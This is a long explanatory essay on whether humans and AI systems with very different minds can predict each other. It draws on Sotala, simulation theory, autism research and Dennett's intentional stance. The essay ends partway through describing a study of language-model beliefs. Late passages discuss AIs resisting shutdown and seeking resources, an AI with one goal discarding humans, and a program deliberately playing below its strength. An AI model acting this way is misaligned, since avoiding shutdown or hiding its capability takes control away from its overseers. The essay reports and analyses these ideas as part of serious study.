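# Can humans and an AI with a very different mind understand each other, and could a self-improving AI build its own tools for modelling people?

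## The question and the argument behind it

To model a mind is to represent it well enough to predict or explain what it does. People model one another constantly, using mental faculties that evolved for dealing with other people. An artificial intelligence might have a mind very different from theirs. It is an open question how well people could use those faculties to model the AI, whether the AI would have similar trouble modelling people, and whether an AI that could alter itself would overcome this trouble sooner than people would.

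Kaj Sotala, then at the University of Helsinki, discusses the problem briefly in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), a survey of the ways a mind running on a computer might outperform human minds. Section 5.2 covers what he calls human-centric biases. He writes that people tend to reason about God or an AI as though it were a person, even after explicit instructions not to. In his account, humans probably evolved many specialised ways of inferring other people's beliefs, motives and intentions from slight cues, because they can't observe these directly. Their ancestors never had to model anything other than humans this closely, so people apply human assumptions to any mind they deal with.

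Sotala thinks the disadvantage may be symmetrical to some extent. If an upload, a human mind copied into a computer, went on to modify itself, it might fail to understand how unmodified people behave. An AI designed from scratch may start without any efficient model of human behaviour, meaning one that predicts well without too much computation. People would build up expertise in predicting digital minds, while digital minds could study people and also change themselves to understand people better. Sotala gives digital minds the advantage if self-modification is easy, because what people have learned about them may then go out of date faster than people can replace it.

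Sotala only sketches this argument and hedges almost every clause of it. It also claims less than readers have sometimes taken from the whole paper. Writing for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) in 2013, John Danaher examined the paper as evidence for a "decisive advantage thesis", which holds that future AIs could have significant and possibly decisive advantages over humans. That thesis goes further, because an AI could predict people better than they predict it and still lack the hardware, money or allies to get its way.

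### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. People misjudge minds built unlike their own.
2. An AI with such a mind may begin without an efficient model of people.
3. Both sides can learn.
4. An AI that can alter itself can build specialised modules for understanding people.
5. If alteration is easy, the AI changes faster than people can learn to predict it, so the advantage passes to the AI.

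Premise 4 goes a little beyond the passage it comes from. In section 5.2, Sotala writes only that digital minds may "self-modify to better understand humans". The idea of designing new modules comes from an earlier section, where he argues that specialised parts of a mind outperform general-purpose ones. Combining the two is reasonable, since the modules he lists as candidates in humans include one for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from these. But someone could accept that an AI might come to understand people better through ordinary study, yet doubt that it could engineer a module for the purpose.

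The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is about human psychology, and experiments on people can test it. Premises 2 and 4 are about AI design, specifically what a system contains at the outset and what it could add to itself, so they may hold for one AI and fail for another. Premise 3 involves both psychology and AI design, because psychologists study how people learn, while how an AI learns depends on its developers. Premise 5 compares how fast an AI changes with how fast people catch up, so showing that some AI can improve itself would not establish it without evidence about people as well.

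The asymmetry in premise 5 arises because the AI keeps changing while, as Sotala notes, the core of the human brain has remained the same despite all the technology humans have invented. What an AI learns about people should therefore remain mostly useful, while people's knowledge of the AI becomes outdated with each change. Rapid change makes the AI harder to predict, but it does not by itself make the AI better at predicting people. Sotala's remark about uploads suggests it could even make an AI worse at this, since a mind that began with a human's intuitions about humans could lose them by editing itself.

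The condition in premise 5 may not hold, because Sotala names how easily minds can be modified as one of the two main questions his survey leaves open. General intelligence might rest on a compact theory, or it might be closer to a "swiss army knife" of special tricks accumulated over time. In the second case, improving a mind could be difficult and slow, and people would have longer to adapt.

### Terms

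A cognitive architecture is the lasting organisation of a mind, meaning its parts, how they represent information and how they interact. Researchers also use the term for a theory of that organisation. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, compares it with the architecture of a building, which includes the floors, rooms and doors but not the tables, chairs and people. Similarly, a mind's architecture includes its memory stores and the format of their contents, but not the particular memories. ACT-R, a long-running computer model of human thought, keeps general rules in one store and specific facts in another, and this division stays the same however many facts the system learns. *Thoughts on Architecture* (2023) cites a definition that covers the fixed structures and processes of any mind, natural or artificial.

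The fixed architecture matters for distinguishing premise 3 from premise 4. ACT-R and Soar, another long-established architecture, share a basic layout of modules and connections that learning cannot modify, according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). On Langley's analogy, learning moves the furniture, whereas an AI that altered its own architecture would be moving walls. The distinction is less clear in a neural network, because training sets the strengths of the connections and so determines much of how the network represents things. Still, a person who studies machines for years does not get a new kind of brain for doing so, and premise 4 is the claim that an AI might get something similar.

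An alien mind is one whose cognitive architecture differs greatly from the human one, however it behaves. Sotala's example would be an AI that engineers build on principles from computer science, which might not resemble the human psyche at all. A faithful upload of a human mind would not qualify, at least until it began editing itself.

A mental module is a part of a mind that specialises in processing one kind of information. Face recognition is a commonly proposed example in humans. As Sotala stresses, calling something a module does not imply that genes determine it or that it sits in one spot in the brain.

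A self-improving AI changes its own code, training or parts, or builds its successor, to become more capable. Sotala imagines one that improves its pattern recognition and then notices inefficiencies in itself. Fixing these frees processing time, which it uses to find more things to fix.

ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text, most of it written by people, and usually train further to act as assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue the solution correctly, the model needs some grasp of long multiplication.

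### What "understanding a mind" can mean

Understanding a mind can mean being able to predict what it does, being able to explain how it works, or knowing what it is like to be it. A person can easily have one of these without the others. Most cat owners, for example, can predict when their cat will demand food but could say almost nothing about its brain.

*What is it like to be a bat?* (Nagel, 1974) is the classic discussion of the last sense. Nagel argued that a person could know a great deal about a bat's sonar and behaviour without knowing what being a bat is like for the bat. He called what it is like to be a creature the subjective character of experience, and held that no account of the creature's functional or intentional states captures it.

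Sotala's argument is about prediction. He objects to human-centric assumptions because they produce wrong forecasts, and he expects people to become expert at predicting digital minds. Explanation also matters, because an AI that means to modify itself has to understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible, as Sotala says in his discussion of self-improvement. Some knowledge of the AI's mechanism would also help people, who cannot easily tell from its past behaviour alone which of their expectations will still hold after its next alteration.

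The argument does not depend on the AI having experiences or understanding human ones. An AI that could predict a person's decisions would have the advantage described in premise 5 even if it felt nothing itself and had no idea what grief or hunger feels like.

### Alien architecture and alien behaviour

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the general reason not to judge how alien a mind is by how strangely it acts. Two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet process information differently. Block imagined a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would, by looking up its replies in an enormous store of prepared conversations. He concluded that the machine lacks intelligence, and therefore that whether something is intelligent depends partly on its internal processes. Ben-Yami's reply, *Behaviorism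 and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is not intelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

They disagree about what counts as intelligent, but this matters less for prediction than it might seem. If a machine behaved exactly like a human in every possible circumstance, a person could treat it as human and never predict its behaviour wrongly. Actual machines behave like people only in some range of situations. Outside that range, their different architecture affects what they do, and predictions that treat them as human can fail.

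Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell an early case from chess in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In February 1996, the world champion, Garry Kasparov, saw IBM's computer Deep Blue offer a pawn for a long-term positional advantage. He later called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had found the move by searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations, without the feel for pawn structure that would have suggested it to a grandmaster.

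Kasparov lost that game but won the match. By his account, he won partly by working out the computer's priorities and giving it nothing concrete to calculate towards, while the computer could not do the same to him. A year later he lost to a stronger Deep Blue. This slightly resembles premise 5, in that a person learned to predict one version of a machine and then faced the next. But the resemblance is limited, because IBM's engineers made the changes, not the machine itself, and a strong enough chess program can beat an opponent who predicts it rather well. Deep Blue also won without needing much of a model of Kasparov, so predicting people is only one way to beat them.

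A mind with a human architecture can also behave in alien ways. Sotala describes uploads that exist in many copies and regard their own deletion as acceptable if other copies survive. These uploads would have the same architecture as their human originals, yet they would calmly agree to something that most people would fight.

Language models are harder to place because they behave in both familiar and alien ways, sometimes within a single conversation. Marks and colleagues describe assistants that express frustration when a task goes badly, though they know of nothing in the training of Anthropic's model, Claude, that directly encourages this. They also list errors that few people would make, such as models that are otherwise good at mathematics stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They guess that when the network makes these errors, it is trying to portray a human-like character but lacks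 the ability to do it properly. If so, the intentions would be familiar and the errors would come from the underlying network. A person relying on ordinary social intuition would expect the frustration but not the arithmetic errors.

### Minds trained on human writing

Sotala's survey divides digital minds into uploads, which closely copy a human being, and artificial general intelligences, which may not be based on humans at all. Today's leading AI systems do not fit well into either category. Their neural architectures are very different from human brains, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge on the Alignment Science Blog of the AI company Anthropic. But developers first train these systems to predict books, news articles, forum discussions and other human writing, and a working model of the people who wrote a text helps to predict it.

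A system that has learned to continue human stories and arguments already has some model of people before anyone uses it, however foreign its internal workings may be. This clearly fits poorly with premise 2. But Sotala claimed only that an AI *may* start without such a model, which could still be true of one trained on something else.

The effect on premise 1 is disputed. Marks and colleagues think that a language model learns to simulate many characters and that further training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On that view, it often makes sense to reason about the assistant as one would about a person, a habit that Sotala counted as a handicap. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully this explains what assistants do.

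Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system can predict people without resembling them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the same online supplement, they imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a particular bar. Learning this would not make her drunk, and her predictions would get worse if she were. They argue that a language model likewise has to predict many different people, which is a different task from being one of them, and that its human-like manner masks something unfamiliar. If they are right, training on human text makes premise 1 more serious than it was in 2012, because the system's conversation now encourages assumptions that its architecture does not support.

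The analogy shows that a predictor need not share the states it predicts, but premise 1 depends on how often someone who treats the assistant as a person will guess wrong, which the analogy does not establish. That rate may also change as training methods change. Yudkowsky and Soares note that early language models such as GPT-2 learned only by predicting text, whereas developers now also train their systems on computer-generated mathematics problems and on evaluations by other AI models.

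## How people understand other minds, and what happens when minds differ

Premise 1 claims that people misjudge minds built unlike their own. Whether they do depends partly on how they judge minds in general, and philosophers and psychologists have mostly argued over two answers. According to simulation theory, people understand others by running their own mental processes on the other person's situation. According to theory theory, they apply learned general knowledge of how minds work. Either method works well enough for understanding a neighbour, but the two can give very different results for a mind built unlike a human one.

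### Two missed flights

*The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) describes two travellers who reach the airport too late for their flights. Mr Crane misses his by a wide margin, and Mr Tees only just misses his. Most people say straight away that Mr Tees is more upset, although both men are equally stuck.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, revised 2017) traces modern simulation theory to two 1986 articles, one by Robert Gordon and one by Jane Heal. A third philosopher, Alvin Goldman, later developed the theory in the most detail.

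Suppose Anna wonders how Mr Tees feels. In Goldman's version, she goes through three stages. First, she imagines wanting to catch the plane and learning that it has just left, and she runs these pretend states through the same mental process that makes her annoyed when her own plans fail, which produces pretend annoyance. Second, she turns her attention inward and recognises the state as annoyance. Third, she judges that Mr Tees is annoyed. When she does the same for Mr Crane, the pretend annoyance is milder. She never needs a general rule about near misses, because she uses her own reactions instead.

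Gordon leaves out introspection. In his version, Anna imagines being Mr Tees rather than imagining herself in his situation, and this already amounts to representing his state of mind. To work out what he believes, she asks what is true from his point of view. The distinction matters most with people unlike oneself. A calm flyer may well get a different answer by imagining being a nervous flyer than by imagining herself in the nervous flyer's seat.

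Theory theorists, who include the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, think that Anna uses a body of knowledge about minds, most of which she could not put into words. One principle might be that, other things being equal, people decide to do what they believe will get them what they want. To compare the travellers, Anna needs another principle, perhaps that people mind a failure more when they came close to success. She applies it to both men and infers that Mr Tees is more upset. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two approaches to ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, or build a model and see what it does. In simulation theory, people use their own minds as the model.

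Theory theorists disagree about where this knowledge comes from. Gopnik and Wellman think children build it much as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and revising them when evidence contradicts them. Nativists think much of it is innate, and that its core is a mental module that matures as the child grows.

The usual test in children involves a doll, Sally, who puts a ball in a basket and goes away. A second doll moves the ball to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Four-year-olds generally give the right answer, the basket, and three-year-olds don't. This fits the picture of the child as a scientist. But in 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants looked longer when an actor searched for a toy somewhere other than where she believed it was, even when her belief was false. Psychologists still dispute whether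 the infants were really attributing beliefs.

This disagreement matters for premise 1. If people have a general ability to build theories of minds, they could in principle build one for an alien mind. But if evolution supplied the core of the theory, that core is about human minds and may be hard to replace.

### What each theory predicts about an alien mind

Daniel Dennett objected to simulation theory in 1987 with the example of a very different system. A person can pretend to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, but what she imagines happening will depend on what she knows about bridges. Dennett thought that pretending to have someone else's beliefs was no different, so simulation would itself be a way of using a theory. Heal and Goldman replied that simulating a radically different system, such as a bridge, does require a theory of it, but that a person can simulate a similar system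 by running a similar process in herself. They held that people are similar enough to one another for this to work.

Their concession about the bridge also applies, to some degree, to an alien mind. Without a theory of such a mind, someone who puts herself in its place ends up predicting what she would do herself.

Simulation theorists disagree about how similar the two minds must be. Many require the simulator to reuse the same type of mechanism that produces the state in the other mind. Heal objects to making this part of the definition of simulation. She imagines that people have two decision-making mechanisms, one for real beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones, which both follow the same logical principles. An imagined decision would then come from a different mechanism than a real one, but she thinks it could still simulate the real one. By her standard, a person could simulate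 an AI with completely different machinery, as long as the AI reasoned from beliefs and desires to decisions by roughly human principles. Under either definition, the prediction will be right only to the extent that the person's reasoning matches the AI's.

Heal also limits simulation to reasoning. If Anna knows that a friend wants sushi and believes he can order it from a certain restaurant, she can work out what he'll do by imagining the same want and belief. But if she knows that he has taken a certain drug, she can't work out its effects by imagining them. She needs information about the drug. Similarly, a person might follow an alien mind's reasoning towards a goal quite well, but be unable to imagine the errors and quirks that come from how it is built.

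According to theory theory, an alien mind is a new subject to study. Principles that are true of people may be false of it, and someone who applies them anyway will make mistakes, but she can learn better ones with enough time and evidence. Both theories therefore predict errors at first. They disagree about whether she can correct her ordinary method of understanding others or must replace it.

Most researchers now think that people use both methods. Some of the better evidence for simulation comes from a 2003 brain-scanning experiment on disgust, in which Bruno Wicker and colleagues showed people videos of disgusted faces and later had them inhale foul smells. The same brain region, the left anterior insula, responded to both. Simulation theorists take this as a sign that people recognise disgust partly by undergoing something like it. The overlap alone proves little, because the region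 might become active after people have recognised the expression by other means.

Huntington's disease, which damages this mechanism among much else, provides a stronger test. Patients have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, although they see the faces properly and know what disgust is. They can still recognise disgust from visual cues other than the face. The philosopher Luca Barlassina concluded that people recognise disgust from faces by simulation and from other cues by using knowledge.

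*Folk Psychology* (2011), a critique reprinted in a philosopher's collected papers, rejects Gordon's and Goldman's arguments for simulation theory and calls the theory very implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the consensus view as a mixture of methods, but adds that the evidence does not establish how much each contributes. Simulation's share matters for premise 1 because the more people rely on simulation, the worse they should be at understanding an alien mind.

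### One's own brain as the hypothesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a reason to think that people rely heavily on their own brains to understand others. In *Sympathetic Minds*, on the website Read the Sequences, he argues that brains are too complex for anyone to understand in the way that people understand gravity or cars. Someone who observed a brain from the outside and tried to build a theory from scratch would not think of good hypotheses within a lifetime. He says people get around this because their own brains are very similar to the ones they want to explain, so they can make their own brain behave like the other person's and use it as the hypothesis.

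In *Empathic Inference*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, joaolkf calls this method empathic inference and notes that it takes far less effort than modelling a brain as a physical system, but does not reveal the mechanism behind the reaction. Anna can tell that Mr Tees is annoyed without knowing how brains produce annoyance.

Yudkowsky's claim is plausible for a complete theory of a brain, but people seldom need one. A teetotaller can predict that a friend will be unsteady after five glasses of wine just from having watched other people drink. Nurses learn what patients with dementia are likely to do in the evening. Garry Kasparov worked out Deep Blue's priorities well enough to win the 1996 match, almost certainly without searching millions of positions himself. In each case the person learned some regularities in a narrow range of behaviour without modelling the rest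 of the mind.

A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that these people borrow more from their own minds than they realise. Kasparov had to think of the machine as having preferences before he could ask what they were, and he may have got that idea from his own case. Learned knowledge also accumulates over generations, whereas Yudkowsky's argument concerns what one person could do from nothing. So the examples don't refute him, but they do show that people can predict parts of a mind's behaviour without a brain like it, if the behaviour is regular and they can watch enough of it. Yudkowsky thinks that empathy is only one way to predict a mind, and that an AI could instead run a separate model of a person.

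### Projection

Simulating other people's minds makes them easy to understand but also leads to errors. According to simulation theorists, people by default attribute their own current states to others and adjust only when they notice a relevant difference. Adjusting takes effort because they have to keep their own beliefs and preferences out of the simulation, so they should often make egocentric errors, attributing to others the states they would be in themselves. One example is the curse of knowledge, in which people assume that others know what they know. A teacher who has understood fractions for thirty years may have trouble seeing what is hard about them.

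People can anthropomorphise, or project human traits onto things that aren't people, in the same way. In Yudkowsky's (2006) example, someone who blames lightning on Thor's anger is proposing a very complicated cause, since anger takes a great deal of mental machinery. The explanation feels simple because listeners have that machinery too, so nobody has to describe it. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, are much simpler than a brain but take much longer to explain.

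He finds the same mistake in *The Matrix*, where an AI called Agent Smith interrogates coolly at first but shows disgust on his face under stress. The filmmakers gave him human emotions and a human way of holding them back. People who assumed this about a real AI would look for signs of strain that it might never show.

To show that people reason like this even when told not to, Sotala cites a 1996 paper by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil on how people conceive of God. The paper partly supports premise 1 by suggesting that the habit survives correction. But applying it to AI is a large step, because believers who expect God to behave like a person get little feedback that could show them to be wrong, while someone who expects this of a program may discover the mistake within minutes.

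Sotala also cites the economist George Loewenstein, who reported in 2005 that calm people often overestimate how much self-control they would have when emotional or aroused. They make this mistake even though the mind they are predicting is their own, with the same memories. They presumably know that anger and desire weaken self-control, but they seem either not to use this knowledge or to give it too little weight against how they feel at the time. Heal's limit on simulation would explain the error, since arousal affects decisions more like a drug than like a reason.

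People make egocentric errors even when the differences between them are small. They keep assuming that others see what they see because the assumption is usually right. Two people looking at the same street, for example, will see nearly the same things. People therefore have little reason to lose the habit before they meet a mind for which it fails.

joaolkf thinks that the habit already misleads people about AI, because they imagine themselves in its place and conclude that a very intelligent machine would have to be benevolent, or malignant. The entry adds that an AI will have no human-like motivations unless someone explicitly programs them in. For language models this is doubtful, given the frustration that some of them express, apparently without deliberate training. Whether the expressed frustration reflects anything like a human motive is another matter.

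### Autistic and non-autistic people

If small differences between minds cause misreadings, groups of people whose minds differ should misread each other. Researchers have studied this most closely in autism. For a long time psychologists explained autistic people's social difficulties as a deficit in theory of mind. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton proposed the double empathy problem, arguing that autistic and non-autistic people differ in outlook and experience and misread each other. Non-autistic people rarely notice their own mistakes because they are the majority and set the standard.

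Edey, Cook and colleagues tested this with animated triangles in *Interaction Takes Two* (2016). In earlier versions of the task, participants watched two triangles move and said what mental states the movements conveyed. Autistic people tended to give fewer or less fitting descriptions, but non-autistic experimenters had made the animations. Edey and colleagues had autistic and non-autistic adults make their own animations by moving the triangles by hand to show, for example, one surprising the other. Each group then interpreted animations made by both.

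The autistic participants moved the triangles more jerkily, with sharper changes of speed. Non-autistic participants read animations by other non-autistic people better than those by autistic people, so each group had difficulty reading the other. But the autistic participants read their own group's animations no better than the other group's, as they should have if a mismatch were the whole explanation. *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* mentions further studies in which non-autistic people found autistic people's mental states harder to interpret.

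In *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 49 people in the UK and 48 in Japan, about half of them autistic in each country. Participants made six animations on a tablet, three showing mental interactions (arguing, surprising and teasing) and three showing plain actions (following, searching and dancing). Some months later, each participant watched 144 animations and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely each of the six words was to be the intended one. The score was the rating for the right word minus the average rating for the other five.

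In the UK, non-autistic people scored about 7 points lower on the autistic group's mental animations than on their own group's. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, ran from about 16 points lower to 1 point higher, so this comparison alone was not conclusive. When the analysis included the action animations, the gap was nearly 9 points and the interval no longer included zero. As in 2016, autistic participants had no advantage with their own group's animations.

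The gap was about as large for dancing and searching as for teasing, which suggests that the non-autistic participants had trouble reading the movements, whether or not these conveyed mental states. The gap was also small compared with how hard the task was overall. Non-autistic people in the UK scored roughly 15 out of 100 on the autistic group's mental animations and 22 on their own group's.

Another result fits simulation theory fairly well. UK participants were about 2 points more accurate for each standard deviation of similarity between an animation's jerkiness and that of their own movements. This pattern would be expected if people interpret a movement by asking what they would mean by it. In Japan, though, Schuster and colleagues found no effect of similarity and no difference between the groups. Japanese non-autistic people read both groups' animations equally well. The researchers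 suspect that the task does not transfer well between cultures, since people in Japan may express less through body movement and rely on other cues. They also report critics' complaint that the double empathy problem is too loosely specified to test properly.

Reading triangles is different from talking to someone. Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020), in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, studied conversation with a version of the children's game of telephone. Each person passes new information to the next, and the experimenters measure how much gets through. *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, a later analysis of the same sessions, reports that 72 adults took part, with 24 in autistic chains, 24 in non-autistic chains and 24 in mixed ones. That works out to three chains of eight people for each type. Wilks, Foster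 and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, summarise the study as finding that autistic people passed on spoken information as effectively as non-autistic people, and that less got through when the two groups interacted.

This is the pattern the double empathy problem predicts, and many people cited it as such. But there were only three chains of each type, and one forgetful person near the start of a chain lowers the result for everyone after them.

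Catherine Crompton and colleagues therefore ran a larger study with a more diverse sample. Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre's *Communication between autistic and non autistic people* (2024) lists it as a registered report, a format in which a journal accepts the design before the results are known, so publication doesn't depend on how striking they are. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025), autistic and non-autistic people communicated differently but equally successfully, which suggests that the loss in mixed chains did not recur.

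Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) reports that the mixed pairs did have lower rapport. Non-autistic people preferred interacting with other non-autistic people, while autistic people preferred learning from other autistic people. Rapport was better when people knew whether their partner was autistic.

Together with the university's account, this means that how well people got on did not match how much they understood. That should lower confidence in research that asks people how well they understand each other. *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions* (Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson, 2023) reports a survey in which autistic and non-autistic people both believed that they read their own group better than the other. They may be right, but an awkward conversation could leave the same impression even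 if nobody had misunderstood anything.

### Understanding people by rule

When empathic inference gives the wrong answer, a person can fall back on explicit knowledge. Some autistic people work out and apply rules for dealing with non-autistic people, such as how long to hold eye contact or what "we must have lunch some time" usually means. They do consciously what theory theorists think everyone does tacitly. Their example shows that people can learn to deal with minds they find unintuitive.

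The strain of relying on learned social rules is harder to measure. Schuster and colleagues discuss camouflaging, in which autistic people hide or adapt their behaviour to meet other people's expectations, and cite research that associates it with anxiety, depression and suicidality. But camouflaging involves more than learning rules, and the association doesn't show that it causes these problems. The strain may come more from hiding one's natural behaviour for hours at a time than from working out what others are thinking. Someone who learned rules for predicting an AI would still have to pay attention, but would have little reason to hide their natural behaviour.

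Simulation can also help people notice when a rule fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boy, Jimmy, who is happy every time he finds a dollar. Anyone who knows this can predict his mood without simulating him. But suppose the dollar belongs to a friend who has been crying about losing it. Most people would see at once that the rule may not apply, even if no one had told them about this exception, perhaps because they put themselves in Jimmy's place.

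With an alien mind, common sense about people doesn't provide that check, or it gives false alarms. A user may have learned from long experience that an AI system handles contracts reliably. If the system is about to fail on an unusual contract, her common sense about people may not warn her, because a contract the system gets wrong may look ordinary to a lawyer. She would have to learn the exceptions from experience, as she learned the rule.

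### From human differences to an AI

Autistic and non-autistic people differ far less from each other than either group would from an alien mind. Yudkowsky cites the psychic unity of humankind, the idea in evolutionary psychology that any complex piece of mental machinery must be present in all humans because of how evolution works. He adds that people in every known culture show the basic emotions with the same facial expressions. The Japanese results suggest that people who share this machinery can still express themselves differently. But two humans who misread each other can still draw on many shared experiences, including hunger, pain and childhood.

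The evidence doesn't establish that misreading gets worse as minds grow further apart, or that it must be very bad with an AI. The clearest difficulty arose with movements, which people interpret partly through their own bodies. Most people deal with today's AI systems through language, and in the study closest to that situation, the larger one by Crompton and colleagues, the difference between groups apparently disappeared. A shared language may have helped people understand each other despite their differences. Language models share much of that language too, though they didn't learn it by living as people do.

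People are probably most at risk of projecting their own minds onto a system that seems human enough to trigger empathic inference but differs from humans in important ways. An engineer predicting how a suspension bridge will behave uses theory from the start, because a bridge doesn't seem human enough to invite empathy. An AI that converses like a helpful colleague therefore probably carries more of this risk than one that communicates in tables of numbers, even if the second has the stranger architecture.

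People usually know that they are dealing with an AI. In Crompton's larger study, knowing that a partner was autistic improved rapport, but it is unclear whether it improved anyone's predictions. Barrett and Keil's finding, as Sotala reports it, suggests that people can know a mind isn't human and still treat it as human. Knowing might only make them more willing to accept correction afterwards.

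To correct for projecting their own minds onto others, people need to know how minds differ. *The social self*, a recent review of research on communication between people, describes a concept called mind-space. People learn how traits vary together across the individuals they meet, so they can use some of a person's traits to guess others and infer what that person will think in a given situation. For instance, someone who can explain a difficult theorem can almost certainly also count the letters in a short word. But people learn these correlations from other humans, and an AI may combine traits that never occur together in a person. If it does, even someone who carefully avoids projecting herself onto it will misjudge it, because she knows only how human minds differ.

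## Predicting an AI from its behaviour and goals

Someone might be able to predict an alien mind without knowing how it thinks. If she knows its goals, she can work out what it would be sensible for it to do, and expect that. Daniel Dennett, who raised the objection about pretending to be a suspension bridge, also gave the standard account of this method. He distinguished three stances, or strategies for predicting a system, and often explained them with a chess-playing computer.

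### Three ways to predict a chess program

Suppose Anna is playing chess against a computer and has carelessly left her queen where the computer can capture it without losing a piece in return. Taking the physical stance would mean predicting the computer's next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but not in practice. Taking the design stance would mean assuming that the program works as its programmers intended and following the code to find the move. That is less work, but still far too much to do by hand, and she would get the wrong answer if the program had a bug.

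Taking the intentional stance, Anna assumes that the computer knows the rules and the position, wants to win, and acts rationally on what it knows and wants. She predicts within a second or two that it will take the queen, and she needs no knowledge of programming to do so.

The intentional stance resembles simulation, because Anna finds the sensible move by thinking about the position herself. But she doesn't have to assume that the computer thinks the same way. Deep Blue and Kasparov chose their moves very differently, yet either would have taken a free queen. Premise 1 therefore has less force when people know a system's goal and the system is good at achieving it.

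### Expecting the win but not the moves

Anna's own skill at chess limits how well she can find good moves. Against a much stronger program, she will often be wrong about its next move, but she can be almost certain that she will lose. This point is associated with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who argued that people could not foresee events once machines had surpassed human intelligence.

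If Anna could always predict the program's move, she could play it herself and be as strong as the program. She isn't, so her predictions must fail in some positions. She will still predict many moves correctly, because many positions have only one good move. Her confidence about the game's result comes from the program's record against players better than her.

A biology experiment also suggests that an outcome can be easier to predict than how it comes about. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, another page from Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, describes how Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles in the late 1970s under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. The beetles did keep their numbers down, but none did so by eating less. Some became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals with a preference for larvae. Someone who knew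 what the conditions favoured could have predicted the smaller populations, but would probably have guessed that the beetles would show restraint. The experiment is only an analogy for predicting an AI, because natural selection isn't a mind.

Yudkowsky and Soares use it to warn that people tend to consider only the options that a human with the same goal would consider. Their example is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a prominent AI researcher, who suggested giving advanced AIs the single goal of finding simple explanations for what they observe. He expected such an AI to protect humans, since humans produce science and art. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI could build devices that generate complicated data from a simple hidden seed and then reveal the seed. These devices would supply simple explanations far faster than any human culture could.

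They recommend asking how one could get even more of the goal if one cared about nothing else. The answer can rule options out, but it won't reveal what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would do, because the AI might find something better still. If a person can see a better way to the goal than keeping humans around, the AI probably won't keep humans around to serve that goal. This reasoning depends on the AI having only one goal. An AI that wanted simple explanations and also cared a little about people might well protect people.

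It may be possible to predict some of an AI's behaviour without knowing its goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that the same means are useful for very different goals. Money and computing power help with almost any goal, and an AI usually has to keep running to achieve one. A capable AI would therefore probably seek money and computing power and try to avoid being switched off, whether it wanted to cure malaria or prove theorems.

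Chess programs show one limit of this claim. More computing power would help a chess program win, but an ordinary one never tries to get more because it only searches through moves on the board. The claim is about systems that can make plans to acquire resources and carry them out. It also leaves open how much these systems would try to acquire, since an AI with one afternoon's work to do may have little use for a large sum of money.

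### Unknown goals and inconsistent choices

The intentional stance gives wrong answers when people are mistaken about the goal. Suppose a company has set its chess program to let beginners win. Anna, a beginner, leaves her queen where the program could take it for free, but the program moves a pawn instead. If she assumes it is trying to win, she will conclude that it is bad at chess. Watching more games may not help, because a weak program and one that lets beginners win could play the same moves until they face a strong player.

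The stance also fails when a system doesn't act consistently on any set of beliefs. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, whether 3 + 5 = 8. It reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. No single belief about the sum explains all of this. They attribute it to a strong bias towards answering "no" to such questions, perhaps because the model treats them as trick questions.

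Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it helps to treat language models as having beliefs. They gave the models 500 cases in each of three settings. The models had to judge whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

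Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 different responses for each case, including probability estimates, yes-or-no decisions and bets at stated odds. A coherent agent's responses should be consistent with each other. For example, if it gives an event a 60% chance, it shouldn't turn down a bet on that event at two-to-one odds.

They then fitted a statistical model that represented the language model's degree of belief in each case as a single number between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no decisions, the log-odds of choosing an action were *a* + *b* × the log-odds of the belief, where *a* and *b* were constants for each type of question. A stronger belief that the patient was ill therefore always pushed the decision in the same direction. Smolin and Wilder inferred the degree of belief from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest.

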